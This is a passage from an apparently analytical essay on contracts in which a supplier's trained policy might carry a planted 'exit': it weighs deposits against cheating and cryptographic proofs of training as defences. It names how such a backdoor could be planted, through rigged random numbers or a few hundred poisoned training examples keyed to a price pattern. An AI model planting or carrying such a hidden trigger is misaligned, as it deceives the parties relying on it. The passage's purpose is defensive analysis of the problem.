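d\,(200 + D) \ge 40, \qquad \text{so} \quad D \ge \frac{40}{d} - 200
$$

If B has a 10 percent chance of proving it, the deposit has to be 200, rising to 600 at 5 percent and 3,800 at 1 percent. A deposit that A loses automatically avoids this problem and spares B most of the trouble of going to court.

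But a deposit makes honest suppliers pay for accidents. If an honest A has a 2 percent chance of failing because of a software fault, a deposit of 40 costs it 0.8 on average, plus the interest it could have earned on the money. That is reasonable in the example, but the cost would be much higher for a robot arm that fails one job in ten.

A fixed deposit can also turn out to be too small, because A gains more from exiting as the spot price rises. The third party could recalculate the deposit every day, asking for more when the price rises and returning some as the contract nears its end. If A refused to add money, the third party would treat that as a failure and pay B what it already held. A sudden jump in the price could still leave B short before A had added anything.

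### What an honest committer gains

An honest A also has reason to want these measures. Suppose it would earn 30 from the contract, but B has been cheated before and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that any supplier will exit, so B expects to lose 25 and refuses. Both sides miss a contract that would have gone well, and A would have paid up to 30 to prove that its policy had no exit.

The deposit provides some of this proof, because it costs an honest supplier much less than a dishonest one. With the figures above, a deposit of 50 costs the honest A about 1 on average, while a supplier that engineers its exit loses all of it. If a supplier refuses to pay the deposit, B has a reason to ask why, though the supplier might just be short of cash.

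A could also prove how it trained the policy. Goldwasser and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let a trainer convince another party that it followed an agreed procedure, without that party having to repeat the training. Since rigged random numbers are enough to plant a backdoor, B has to supply the random numbers itself or have proof that A drew them fairly. Several independent servers could also generate them together, and the result would be fair as long as at least one server was honest. Proving that the training followed the procedure takes considerably more computing than the training alone.

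The proof shows that A followed the agreed procedure, but A could still have used that procedure to plant the exit. Goldwasser and colleagues note that these methods suit a trainer who supplies only computing power, and that the problem is much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise. A chooses its own training data and rewards, so it could include a few hundred examples in which the policy stops after a certain price pattern. B would therefore have to approve the data and the rewards as well. A may regard both as trade secrets, but it could show them to an auditor whom both parties trust.

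The inspection might also reveal an exit that one of A's suppliers had planted. Without the inspection, A could lose its deposit because of an exit it didn't know about.
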